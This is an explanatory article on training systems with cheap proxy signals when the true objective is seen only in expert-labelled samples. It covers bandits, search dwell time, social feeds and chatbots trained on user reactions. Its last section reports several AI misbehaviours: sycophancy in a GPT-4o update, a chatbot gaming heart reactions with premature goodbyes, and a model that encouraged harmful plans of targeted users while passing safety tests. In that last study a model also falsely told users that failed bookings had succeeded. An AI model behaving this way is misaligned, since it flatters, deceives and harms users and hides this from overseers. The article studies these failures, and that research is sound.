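# Optimising a cheap proxy signal when the true objective is seen only in a small expert-labelled sample

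## What is being optimised, and where is the true objective seen?

Many computer systems improve by trying something, receiving a score and adjusting. The score that matters to their designers is often expensive, because a qualified person has to judge each case. Designers therefore tend to train on a proxy signal, a cheaper measurement taken from what users do anyway, such as the seconds they spend on a page (dwell time), their clicks or their thumbs-up votes. The true objective is what the designers want the system to do well on, and they observe it only in cases judged by an expert or another source they trust. A system can keep improving on the proxy while it stalls or gets worse on the true objective, and designers cannot detect this from the proxy logs alone.

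*Introducing Semantic Capability in LinkedIn's Content Search Engine* (2024) describes a search engine for members' posts that aims to increase both how many results a searcher stays on for longer than a set time and how many of the top ten results a language model labels as well written and to the point. Video platforms can log dwell time for every view, but only a few viewers return satisfaction questionnaires. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats the questionnaires as more accurate and the behavioural signals as more plentiful.

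According to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024), the Times publishes over 250 stories a day and has room for 50 to 60 on its home page, nearly half of which it now fills with help from algorithms. The usual algorithm learns from a proxy signal, readers' engagement. Editors can also supply expert judgment by ranking the stories by importance, and the Times combines the two.

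### A page with two articles

A simpler version of that home page has a single slot and two articles, A and B. When a visitor arrives, the site shows one article and logs how long the visitor reads. For a few visits, called the audited sample, editors have also judged how good a choice each article would have been.

The standard model for such a page is the contextual bandit. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applied it to Yahoo's front page. The context, x, is the information the site has when it chooses an article, such as the visitor's location and reading history. The action, a, is the article it shows. There are K actions, one for each article, and here K = 2. Each action has a cost c(a) between 0 and 1, and lower is better. The site can turn dwell time into a cost by flipping its sign and rescaling it, so that the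 cost is 1 if the visitor leaves at once and 0 if they read to the end. A policy, π, is a rule that maps contexts to actions, so π(x) is the article shown in context x. The learner chooses a policy from a set called the policy class, Π.

After each visit, the site knows how the article it showed performed but nothing about the other one. This is called bandit feedback, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. With two articles, the site can easily learn about both by occasionally showing the one that looks worse. Translation is harder. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) estimates that a twenty-word sentence has about 10⁹⁴ possible outputs, and the system can test only one of them. The user's rating of that output doesn't show where the mistakes are or what a correct translation looks like.

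Regret is the cost the learner incurs minus the cost the best policy in Π would have incurred on the same visits. If average regret per visit falls to zero, the learner eventually does as well, on average, as that policy.

In the Yahoo work, clicks are both the signal and the objective, with a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 for no click. On a log of over 33 million events, Li and colleagues' algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored context. Success by this measure does not depend on whether the extra clicks went to better articles.

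### Two sources of cost, and which one counts

Zhang, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits*, added a second source. Their learner starts with nˢ expert-labelled examples, each consisting of a context and the costs of all K actions, so an editor who labels one visit grades both articles. The learner then receives a stream of nᵇ visits. In round t it sees the context xₜ, chooses an action aₜ, and observes the user cost cᵇ(aₜ) of that action only. The superscripts stand for "supervised" and "bandit", so cˢ is the expert's cost and cᵇ is the user's. The setup assumes that contexts follow the same distribution in both sources and that only the costs may differ. This assumption would fail if editors labelled only weekday-morning visits.

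There are now two regrets, depending on whose costs the learner has to answer for:

Rᵇ = Σₜ E[cᵇ(aₜ) | xₜ] − min over π in Π of Σₜ E[cᵇ(π(xₜ)) | xₜ]

Rˢ = Σₜ E[cˢ(aₜ) | xₜ] − min over π in Π of Σₜ E[cˢ(π(xₜ)) | xₜ]

Both sums run over the nᵇ visits of the stream, so Rˢ includes expert costs on visits where the learner observes only user costs.

Zhang and colleagues give an example application for each regret. In their content-display example, the true objective is users' dwell time. The learner tries to minimise cᵇ, which is negative dwell time, with imperfect help from the editors' annotations, cˢ. In their translation example, the expert's judgement is the true objective and user satisfaction is the imperfect proxy. They call this second case the supervised ground truth setting. It also covers a news page whose owners trust their editors more than dwell time.

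The two settings differ in whether the learner keeps observing true costs. When users define the true costs, the stream supplies them indefinitely. A learner could then ignore the experts and still drive its average regret to zero, and the expert labels mainly help it avoid some early mistakes. When experts define the true costs, the number of true observations stays at nˢ however long the system runs, and the stream helps only to the extent that cᵇ resembles cˢ. Zhang and colleagues formalise this resemblance as (α, Δ)-similarity and use it in a guarantee for a learning algorithm. In the best case, where the two sources coincide, the stream can drive regret to zero, which a fixed set of labels cannot do alone.

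The choice of which source to treat as the true one depends on the publisher's goals, and no amount of data can settle it. A publisher that depends on advertising and one that wants an informed public could run the same page, keep the same logs, and compute different regrets from them. In practice, the choice can be a compromise. The Times, for instance, gives up some of one objective for another by guaranteeing every story on some parts of its page a minimum number of showings before the algorithm takes over. Nieman Lab reports that higher minimums can reduce overall engagement, and that the Times team sets the figure with the newsroom, partly using A/B tests.

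Expert labels can be unreliable too. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) had three bilingual annotators re-rate 1,000 product titles from eBay that users had already given one to five stars. The averaged expert ratings and the averaged user ratings had no correlation (−0.05). This can't be blamed on the users alone, because the experts hardly agreed among themselves. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so their ratings could not have tracked anything closely. The format of the question was probably part of the cause, since agreement rose to 0.45 when three other annotators only had to accept or reject a user's rating.

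Translators who mark errors professionally do better, but they still miss many. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave such translators their own finished annotations to review. The translators deleted about a tenth of the errors they had marked and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. The researchers also inserted fake error marks into the annotations, and on average the reviewers left 13% of these untouched for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. A few reviewers accounted for much of that.

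Organisations that need a usable standard therefore follow a set procedure to create one. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process in which experienced raters apply a written protocol and a senior expert decides the cases on which they disagree. Persistent disagreement leads to changes in the protocol or a vote by a larger group. In *Position*, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that every "ground truth" results from choices like these. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom dataset whose makers classed every species of unknown edibility as poisonous and did not record which ones they were. The choice was cautious and perhaps right for a forager, but it also affects any model trained on the data.

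In the formal model, random variation in the experts' labels averages out, though slowly when there are few labels. A bias that the experts share remains and becomes part of the objective, because the learner is by definition judged on cˢ.

### A running example

Suppose the owners of the two-article page have decided that the editors are right. Article A is a solid report and article B is a quiz. The editors put the cost of A at 0.2 and the cost of B at 0.5 for every visitor. The dwell-time costs match the editors' costs in 80% of contexts. In the other 20%, say late evenings on a phone, visitors abandon the report and finish the quiz, so the dwell-time costs are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B.

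| Share of visits | Expert cost of A | Expert cost of B | Dwell cost of A | Dwell cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The best policy by the editors' standard always shows A, at an expert cost of 0.2. The best policy by dwell time shows A to the 80% and B to the 20%. Its dwell cost is 0.2, the lowest possible, but its expert cost is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26, so its expert regret is 0.06 per visit.

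A site that chose at random for each visitor would have an expert cost of 0.35 and a regret of 0.15, so learning from dwell time removes more than half of the avoidable cost. More visits do not reduce it further. After a thousand late-evening visits, the site has a fair estimate of the dwell costs, which are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. After a billion, the estimates are more precise, but the site still shows the quiz. Exploration does not help either, because showing A to some late-evening visitors only measures its dwell cost, which the site had already estimated correctly. The dwell logs would be exactly the same if the editors also preferred the quiz late at night, so only an expert label on a late-evening visit could show which option they prefer.

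The loss also depends on the policy class. If the site could not recognise late-evening visitors and had to show everyone the same article, the average dwell cost would be 0.26 for A and 0.44 for B, so it would choose A and have no expert regret. The regret arises only when the site can vary the article by context, because it can then follow the proxy in the contexts where the proxy is wrong.

### Bias, noise and delay

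Dwell time in this example is biased, meaning that in a recognisable group of visits its average points the wrong way. Practitioners also complain of noisy or late signals, which are different problems with different remedies.

The first case is noise, with the share of errors still at 20%. In every context, a random fifth of visits return the two dwell costs swapped, for reasons unrelated to the visitor or the article. The average dwell cost is then 0.26 for A and 0.44 for B everywhere. The gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.18, so the site needs nearly three times as many visits to detect it, but A still looks better in every context and expert regret goes to zero. The same number of errors did lasting damage only when they were concentrated in one place. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version. If a uniformly random label replaces the right one with probability p, every difference in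 expected cost between a policy and the best one is multiplied by 1 − p, so it keeps its sign as long as p is below 1.

A similar result holds in reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its policy step by step to earn more reward. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that, for one standard method, averaging over more trial runs reduces the variance of each update but does not reduce the error from a biased reward.

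Language models offer some evidence on how far this holds in practice, because developers often train them with automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong, with some errors. If the checker accepts wrong answers at rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at rate ρ⁻, and the errors are otherwise random, the useful signal is multiplied by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. (The random swaps on the news page correspond to J = 0.6, which is 0.18 divided by 0.3.) *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that a model learns more slowly when J is positive, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative.

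Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. In one study, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. In another, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python", and the model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. But random noise isn't always harmless. A different model collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Even if noise only slows learning, the final model is worse when the training budget is fixed.

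A delayed signal is correct on average but arrives late. If the editors graded every visit two months afterwards, the site would make avoidable mistakes while it waited and then correct them. *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025) cites a regret bound for a related class of problems that grows, up to logarithmic factors, as d√T + d^(3/2) E[τ], where T is the number of rounds, d the number of features in the context and E[τ] the expected delay. The delay term does not grow with T, so its contribution to the bound per visit shrinks as T grows. The loss from the biased proxy on the news page is 0.06 × T, which stays at 0.06 per visit however many visits there are.

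Delay becomes a lasting problem when the options change faster than their true outcomes can be observed. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be playing two months later, but a newly released show has no 60-day data. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice between waiting for that data, which slows learning, and using the first days of listening, which reflect the long-term goal only imperfectly. Using the early signal without correction avoids the delay but may introduce bias.

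## Do dwell time and clicks track what people and experts judge to be good?

On the two-article page, dwell time was wrong in one recognisable group of visits. It takes data to tell whether real clicks and dwell times are also wrong in recognisable groups of visits or only at random. Researchers have compared them with people's judgements for about twenty years, first in web search and later in news and social feeds.

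### The 30-second rule in web search

Search companies could not ask every searcher whether a result had helped, so they looked for a sign of satisfaction in their logs. Clicks were an imperfect sign, since people also click on a result because it is near the top of the page or has an attractive caption. A common remedy was to count a click as satisfied only if the searcher stayed on the page for at least 30 seconds, because people were thought to leave useless pages quickly. Fox and colleagues proposed this threshold in 2005, after collecting satisfaction ratings through a browser plug-in.

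Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, examined how well dwell time predicts whether a searcher is satisfied with a click. They sampled 7,500 queries from a commercial search engine's logs. Two judges rated how satisfied the searcher had probably been with each click, and a third decided when they disagreed. The judges rated 83% of the clicks as satisfied. The researchers then dropped most of the satisfied clicks to get a set of 3,204 with equal numbers of satisfied and unsatisfied clicks, on which guessing at random would be right half the time.

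A classifier that used only dwell time was right 56.8% of the time. A classifier that ignored dwell time and used the topic, the page's reading level and features of the query was right 73.7% of the time. Adding raw dwell time raised its accuracy to 74.2%, which was not a significant gain. Accuracy rose to about 81% when the classifier could compare a click's dwell time with those typical of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks on similar pages. Part of that gain may come from better information about the pages, since some of the added features did not use the click's own dwell time.

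A rule that counts a click as satisfied when the searcher stays at least 30 seconds can be wrong in both directions because it ignores differences between pages. One searcher spent 55 seconds on a difficult page about abdominal aortic aneurysms, and judges rated the click as dissatisfied. Another spent 19 seconds on an easy page about what to serve with chicken parmesan and was satisfied.

To study this at a larger scale, Kim and colleagues labelled 91,000 clicks by a rule of thumb, treating a click as dissatisfied if the searcher then rephrased the query. Clicks were more likely to be satisfied than dissatisfied from about 160 seconds on easy pages, 175 on moderate ones and over 200 on the hardest. These figures are not good replacements for the 30-second threshold, because the labels are crude and half the clicks in the set were dissatisfied by design. In real traffic most clicks satisfy,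 so the thresholds would be lower. The ordering by difficulty is more useful, because it implies that a site ranking by raw dwell time would favour hard pages over easy ones that answered the question equally well. More data would not correct this.

*Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* reports that satisfied searchers behave differently from one another, and that models fitted to individuals or groups predict satisfaction better than one model for everybody. *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction* (Kim, Awadallah and colleagues, 2014) notes that estimates of dwell time depend on what information is available. A search engine's own logs give only the time until the next click or query, which includes any time the searcher spent doing something else.

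### What people say about their own feeds

A searcher usually has a task, and a judge can guess whether a page helped with it. Someone reading a feed may have no task, so researchers ask what the person wants to see. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news topics that 698 users listed in their profiles with the topics they clicked on. For 77% of users, the most-clicked topic was on their list. But on average, only 23% of the topics a user had listed or clicked were both listed and clicked. The study attributes this low overlap to the lists, which capture people's main interests better than the breadth of their reading, so the overlap is weak evidence against clicks.

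For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking, which relied on predictions of actions such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

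Overall, participants rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. They also judged the people who wrote those political tweets to be much angrier (0.75 standard deviations). Yet in Twitter's internal experiments, the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. As with the late-evening visitors on the news page, the proxy fails in a group of cases that the platform could recognise.

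The study is limited because it captured one moment, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating about twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling through them. Users' stated preferences would also be a biased proxy for a platform that wanted less hostility overall. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's tweets by the participant's own answers, the top ten became less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

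People who work on rankings report similar conflicts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Many had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to score lower on their company's quality measures, and several said the relationship was stronger for political and health content. This relationship is hard to measure from ordinary logs. If a feed shows posts that score well on either engagement or quality, its low-quality posts will mostly be engaging ones, even if engagement and quality are unrelated among all posts.

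### How longer sessions can be worth less

People can spend more time on a feed without wanting more of what it contains. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who keeps eating crisps but hopes the host will move the bowl, whereas a host who judged by consumption would refill it.

Their model gives the user a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. It gains an average value v̄ from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. With probability p, an item triggers the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. On average, then, the user spends 1/(1 − q) items interested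 and another p/(1 − p) items scrolling on for no benefit. The expected session length T and expected net value S are:

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. With v̄ = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
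| Interest lasts longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot tell the feed worth 10 from the feed worth nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, sessions are always longest when the net value is zero. Slightly beyond that point the user quits, so the platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

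Compulsive content can still be good for the user. Suppose it is also more enjoyable, so that v̄ = 2 + 0.8p. The net value then rises to a peak of 6 when p is 0.5 and sessions are six items long. Sessions are longest, at nearly 14 items, when p is about 0.9, but the net value is then zero again.

The platform in this model tries only to make its users happy, and it fails because it infers happiness from behaviour. The model shows that this can happen, but not how common it is. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as the true objective, a choice that needs defending. The model implies that return visits are a better signal than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to visit, but they are still a coarse signal. In the third row of the table, the user keeps coming back for a net value of 1, although the same content would be worth 5 without the compulsion.

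### The case for engagement, and trials of alternatives

One advantage of engagement signals is that they are plentiful, while most views have no survey answer. Platforms can train models to predict the missing answers, but one company told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real answers.

Ranking by engagement also keeps people on the platform. When researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. The normal feeds in such comparisons also use quality signals, so engagement predictions may not explain the whole difference. There is some evidence of benefits beyond usage. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that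 personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than showing everyone the same bestseller list, though the gains were uneven.

Cunningham and colleagues say that engagement can be gamed, although another argument for using it is that it should be hard to fake at scale, since it takes many people's actions. In 2019, for example, Facebook found that people outside the United States ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for particular ethnic and religious communities. They mainly reposted copied material that had high engagement rates. They had learned what attracts real clicks, so they didn't need fake ones. A survey is harder to manipulate in this way if the platform chooses at random whom to ask.

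Part of the apparent conflict between engagement and quality disappears when engagement is measured over a longer period. Facebook removed some quality terms, including a penalty for clickbait, from the ranking it used for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Platforms often decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. In both cases, a test that short would have favoured the version that led to less usage in the long run.

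Three recent trials measured usage alongside other outcomes. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63%, and Meta tested a ranking based on that model with more than 10 million users.

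*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, compared three survey questions by how well the answers predicted whether a user would return the next day. Predictions from behaviour and background data alone were right 78.0% of the time. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the user's time left accuracy at 78.0%, and adding answers about interests brought it to 78.2%, neither a significant improvement. Adding answers about how likely users were to return for similar posts raised it to 83.0%. The researchers then ran a 14-day trial of a ranking that used predicted answers to this question.

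Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had no access to the platforms' own systems in the third trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned participants to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted, for example, civil comments, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news.

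| Trial | Effect on usage | Effect on other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Total engagement +5.2% | High survey ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Sessions per user +0.03% | Reported content −1.4%, "not interested" feedback −2.6% |
| Stray and colleagues, all five alternatives pooled | Minutes per day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 | Hostility between parties −0.03 standard deviations, slightly worse reported experiences, no effect found on well-being or news knowledge |

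In the two Meta trials, usage and the other measures improved together, which may be partly because the company chose signals it expected to increase usage. In the third trial, participants became slightly less hostile to the other party, by 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, but reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Whether the alternative feeds were better therefore depends on which of these outcomes is the true objective.

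The survey comparison by Bakhshi and colleagues is fair evidence that behaviour can predict retention just as well without people's judgements of a video. The survey question that did help asked users to forecast that same outcome. But a company that cares whether its users' time was well spent has no reason to drop the "worth your time" question because it fails to predict return visits, since value and return visits can differ widely in the crisps model.

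### Using one trusted behaviour to interpret the others

Some user behaviours are better evidence of value than others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) estimate how strongly each behaviour indicates value by relating it to an "anchor", a rare behaviour whose meaning they trust. They applied the method to Twitter notifications, using the "See less often" button as the anchor and assuming that users never press it on a notification they value.

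Suppose, for illustration, that users press the button on 2% of the notifications they do not value and never on the others. If they press it on 0.1% of the notifications they replied to, then 0.1/2, or 5%, of those notifications had no value to them. A reply therefore implies value with 95% probability.

The same calculation can go wrong for clicks. Suppose users press the button on 1.4% of the notifications they clicked. Dividing by 2% suggests that 70% of these had no value, so a click would count against a tweet. But people who have clicked have read the tweet and are more ready to judge it. If they press the button on 4% of the clicked notifications that they do not value, the share without value is only 35%. Similarly, in the real data, a model that ignored the link between clicking and pressing the button estimated the probability of value after a click at 0.32, below the starting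 assumption of 0.5. Including the link raised the estimate to 0.65.

The full method solves equations of this kind for combinations of behaviours. It requires that users press the button at different rates for valued and unvalued notifications, whatever else they did. Pressing it must not lead to any of the other behaviours, and a press must be equally strong evidence about value whatever the user did beforehand. On Twitter, the estimated probability of value was 0.80 after a user lingered on a tweet for more than 6 seconds and 0.95 after more than 12. The estimate for the same behaviour also varied with the situation. After a long stay in the app, it was 0.91 if the notification had brought the user there, and 0.64 if the user was already in the app and clicked on it.

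These figures depend on rough assumptions about which notifications people valued. To estimate how people behave when they do and do not value a notification, Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that none of the random ones had value and that half of the chosen ones did. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, the chosen notifications would get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value, and the method would count those clicks as evidence of value. They acknowledge this risk.

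The anchor can also fail. According to Cunningham and colleagues, only a few percent of users on most platforms use such controls, and some do so to influence what others see. Milli, Belli and Hardt checked that their estimates rank the behaviours in a sensible order, with a retweet counting for more than a click, but did not compare the estimates with users' judgements. They suggest testing whether the inferred values predict users' survey answers, for which a platform would again need an audited sample.

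## What happens when a language model is trained on its users' reactions?

Unlike a feed, which can only rank existing items, a language model writes its own text, so training it on a reaction can lead it to produce whatever wording draws that reaction. Chatbot companies collect reactions without paying for them when users tap thumbs-up, thumbs-down and heart buttons, repeat questions that were answered badly, or stop talking. To train on these reactions, a developer usually fits a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge a reply. The chatbot then writes several replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often combine several reward signals, and the traditional ones come from paid annotators who judge replies under written guidelines.

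### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in one update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them whatever they say.

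The automated tests before launch generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report, cites four employees who said these users were also more likely to come back daily.

Some of OpenAI's own expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too prone to keeping conversations going and validating users in over-the-top language. None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, so they had no figures to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well to it.

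The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and explain known limitations when it announces updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it planned to revise its use of feedback so that long-term user satisfaction counts heavily. That may not be enough, because the sycophantic version had done better on daily return, an obvious measure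 of lasting satisfaction.

The testers' impressions conflicted with the users' ratings, and OpenAI gave more weight to the ratings, which were more plentiful. The testers' impressions were closer to the company's stated objective, since its published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. The A/B test was a poor way to settle the disagreement because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings could be expected to do well on it.

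The episode is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Some of the trouble also predates the update. In March, OpenAI's leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to the same New York Times report, carried by The Star (2025).

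Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers from OpenAI's account that the company trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. Lambert also says the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes, failing only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the thumbs signal would be biased in the same way as dwell time on the two-article page.

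### Turning up the weight on hearts

Meta has run an experiment closer to the missing ablation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply gets a heart, using a million replies, of which 100,000 had received one. They then trained each chatbot version using this model and two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which had been trained on annotators' judgements. Real users saw the three versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts.

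| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Predicted helpfulness | Safety violations on test prompts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Giving hearts more weight in training increased the number of hearts but made replies less helpful. The size of the drop in helpfulness is hard to interpret, because the helpfulness score is a model's prediction of annotators' preferences on a scale with no natural zero. The 9.7% gain in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

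The goodbyes were a form of gaming. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the highest weight started saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving, sometimes several times in a row. But the goodbyes probably explain little of the 28% gain. If an extra 2% of replies got hearts at twice the normal rate, the total would rise by only about 2%.

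Much of the remainder may have come from a change in tone. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may have wanted the cheerful tone. Han and colleagues offer some evidence that hearts measure satisfaction. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and the researchers do not report whether the heart-trained versions kept more users.

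The reward model was a fair predictor of hearts, even under optimisation. It predicted increases of roughly 18% and 33% for the two heart-trained versions, and the real increases were 9.7% and 28%. The larger problem was that hearts are a poor measure of other things that matter in a reply. For example, the heart model was bad at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing requests it should refuse.

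### Which user signals Meta kept

A second Meta project used user signals more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is engagement, so user behaviour defines the true objective, as in Zhang and colleagues' content-display example, and annotators' judgements are a proxy for it.

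The team trained models to predict five reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, giving a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down, and writing feedback. It used only the predictions of continuation and thumbs-up, and only to help choose good replies as training examples. The reward for reinforcement learning came mainly from a model of trained annotators' preferences.

Nie and colleagues give several reasons for not using predicted reactions directly as a reward:

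- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the answer that follows, so a model trained on thumbs prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The researchers connect this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
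- The reward models also paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people engage, and 19.4% in depth, which reflects how much they engage when they do. New versions also brought better annotations and new features, so these figures do not measure the value of the user signals alone. Image generation alone increased breadth by 1.7%. A week is also a short test, since the effects of ranking changes at Facebook and YouTube reversed over months or years.

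Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, when 50–65% was normal for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, the figure was 43.7%. Real users' engagement depth fell by 2.9%, and breadth barely changed. The reward model itself had become unreliable, and it modelled annotators' preferences, so user votes alone cannot be the cause. The team then aimed to keep the rate on real users' prompts below 65%, and later versions increased engagement again.

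Version 12 also used far too many emojis, but not every such habit comes from the reward. In a separate experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, and the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Language models imitate the style of earlier turns in a conversation, so the researchers also had to clean up the training prompts.

### An earlier warning from simulated users

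Before the GPT-4o episode, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had explored how badly training on thumbs ratings could go. The experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by things like drugs or violence. Most simulated users gave good ratings for sound advice, but some would rate the chatbot well if it encouraged them to give in.

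Even when only 2% of the users were of this second kind, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else suitable advice. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no worse than before training. An expert reviewing a random sample of 100 conversations would expect to find only two with the users it was harming.

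Two remedies worked only in part. The researchers mixed general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They also had a language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but not in a travel-booking task where the booking tool failed and users could not see the error. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, and filtering led it to talk users out of booking instead.

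The researchers designed the simulated ratings, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward harmful advice. It does show that a small number of such people can affect training if the model can tell who they are.

### Learning from what users write

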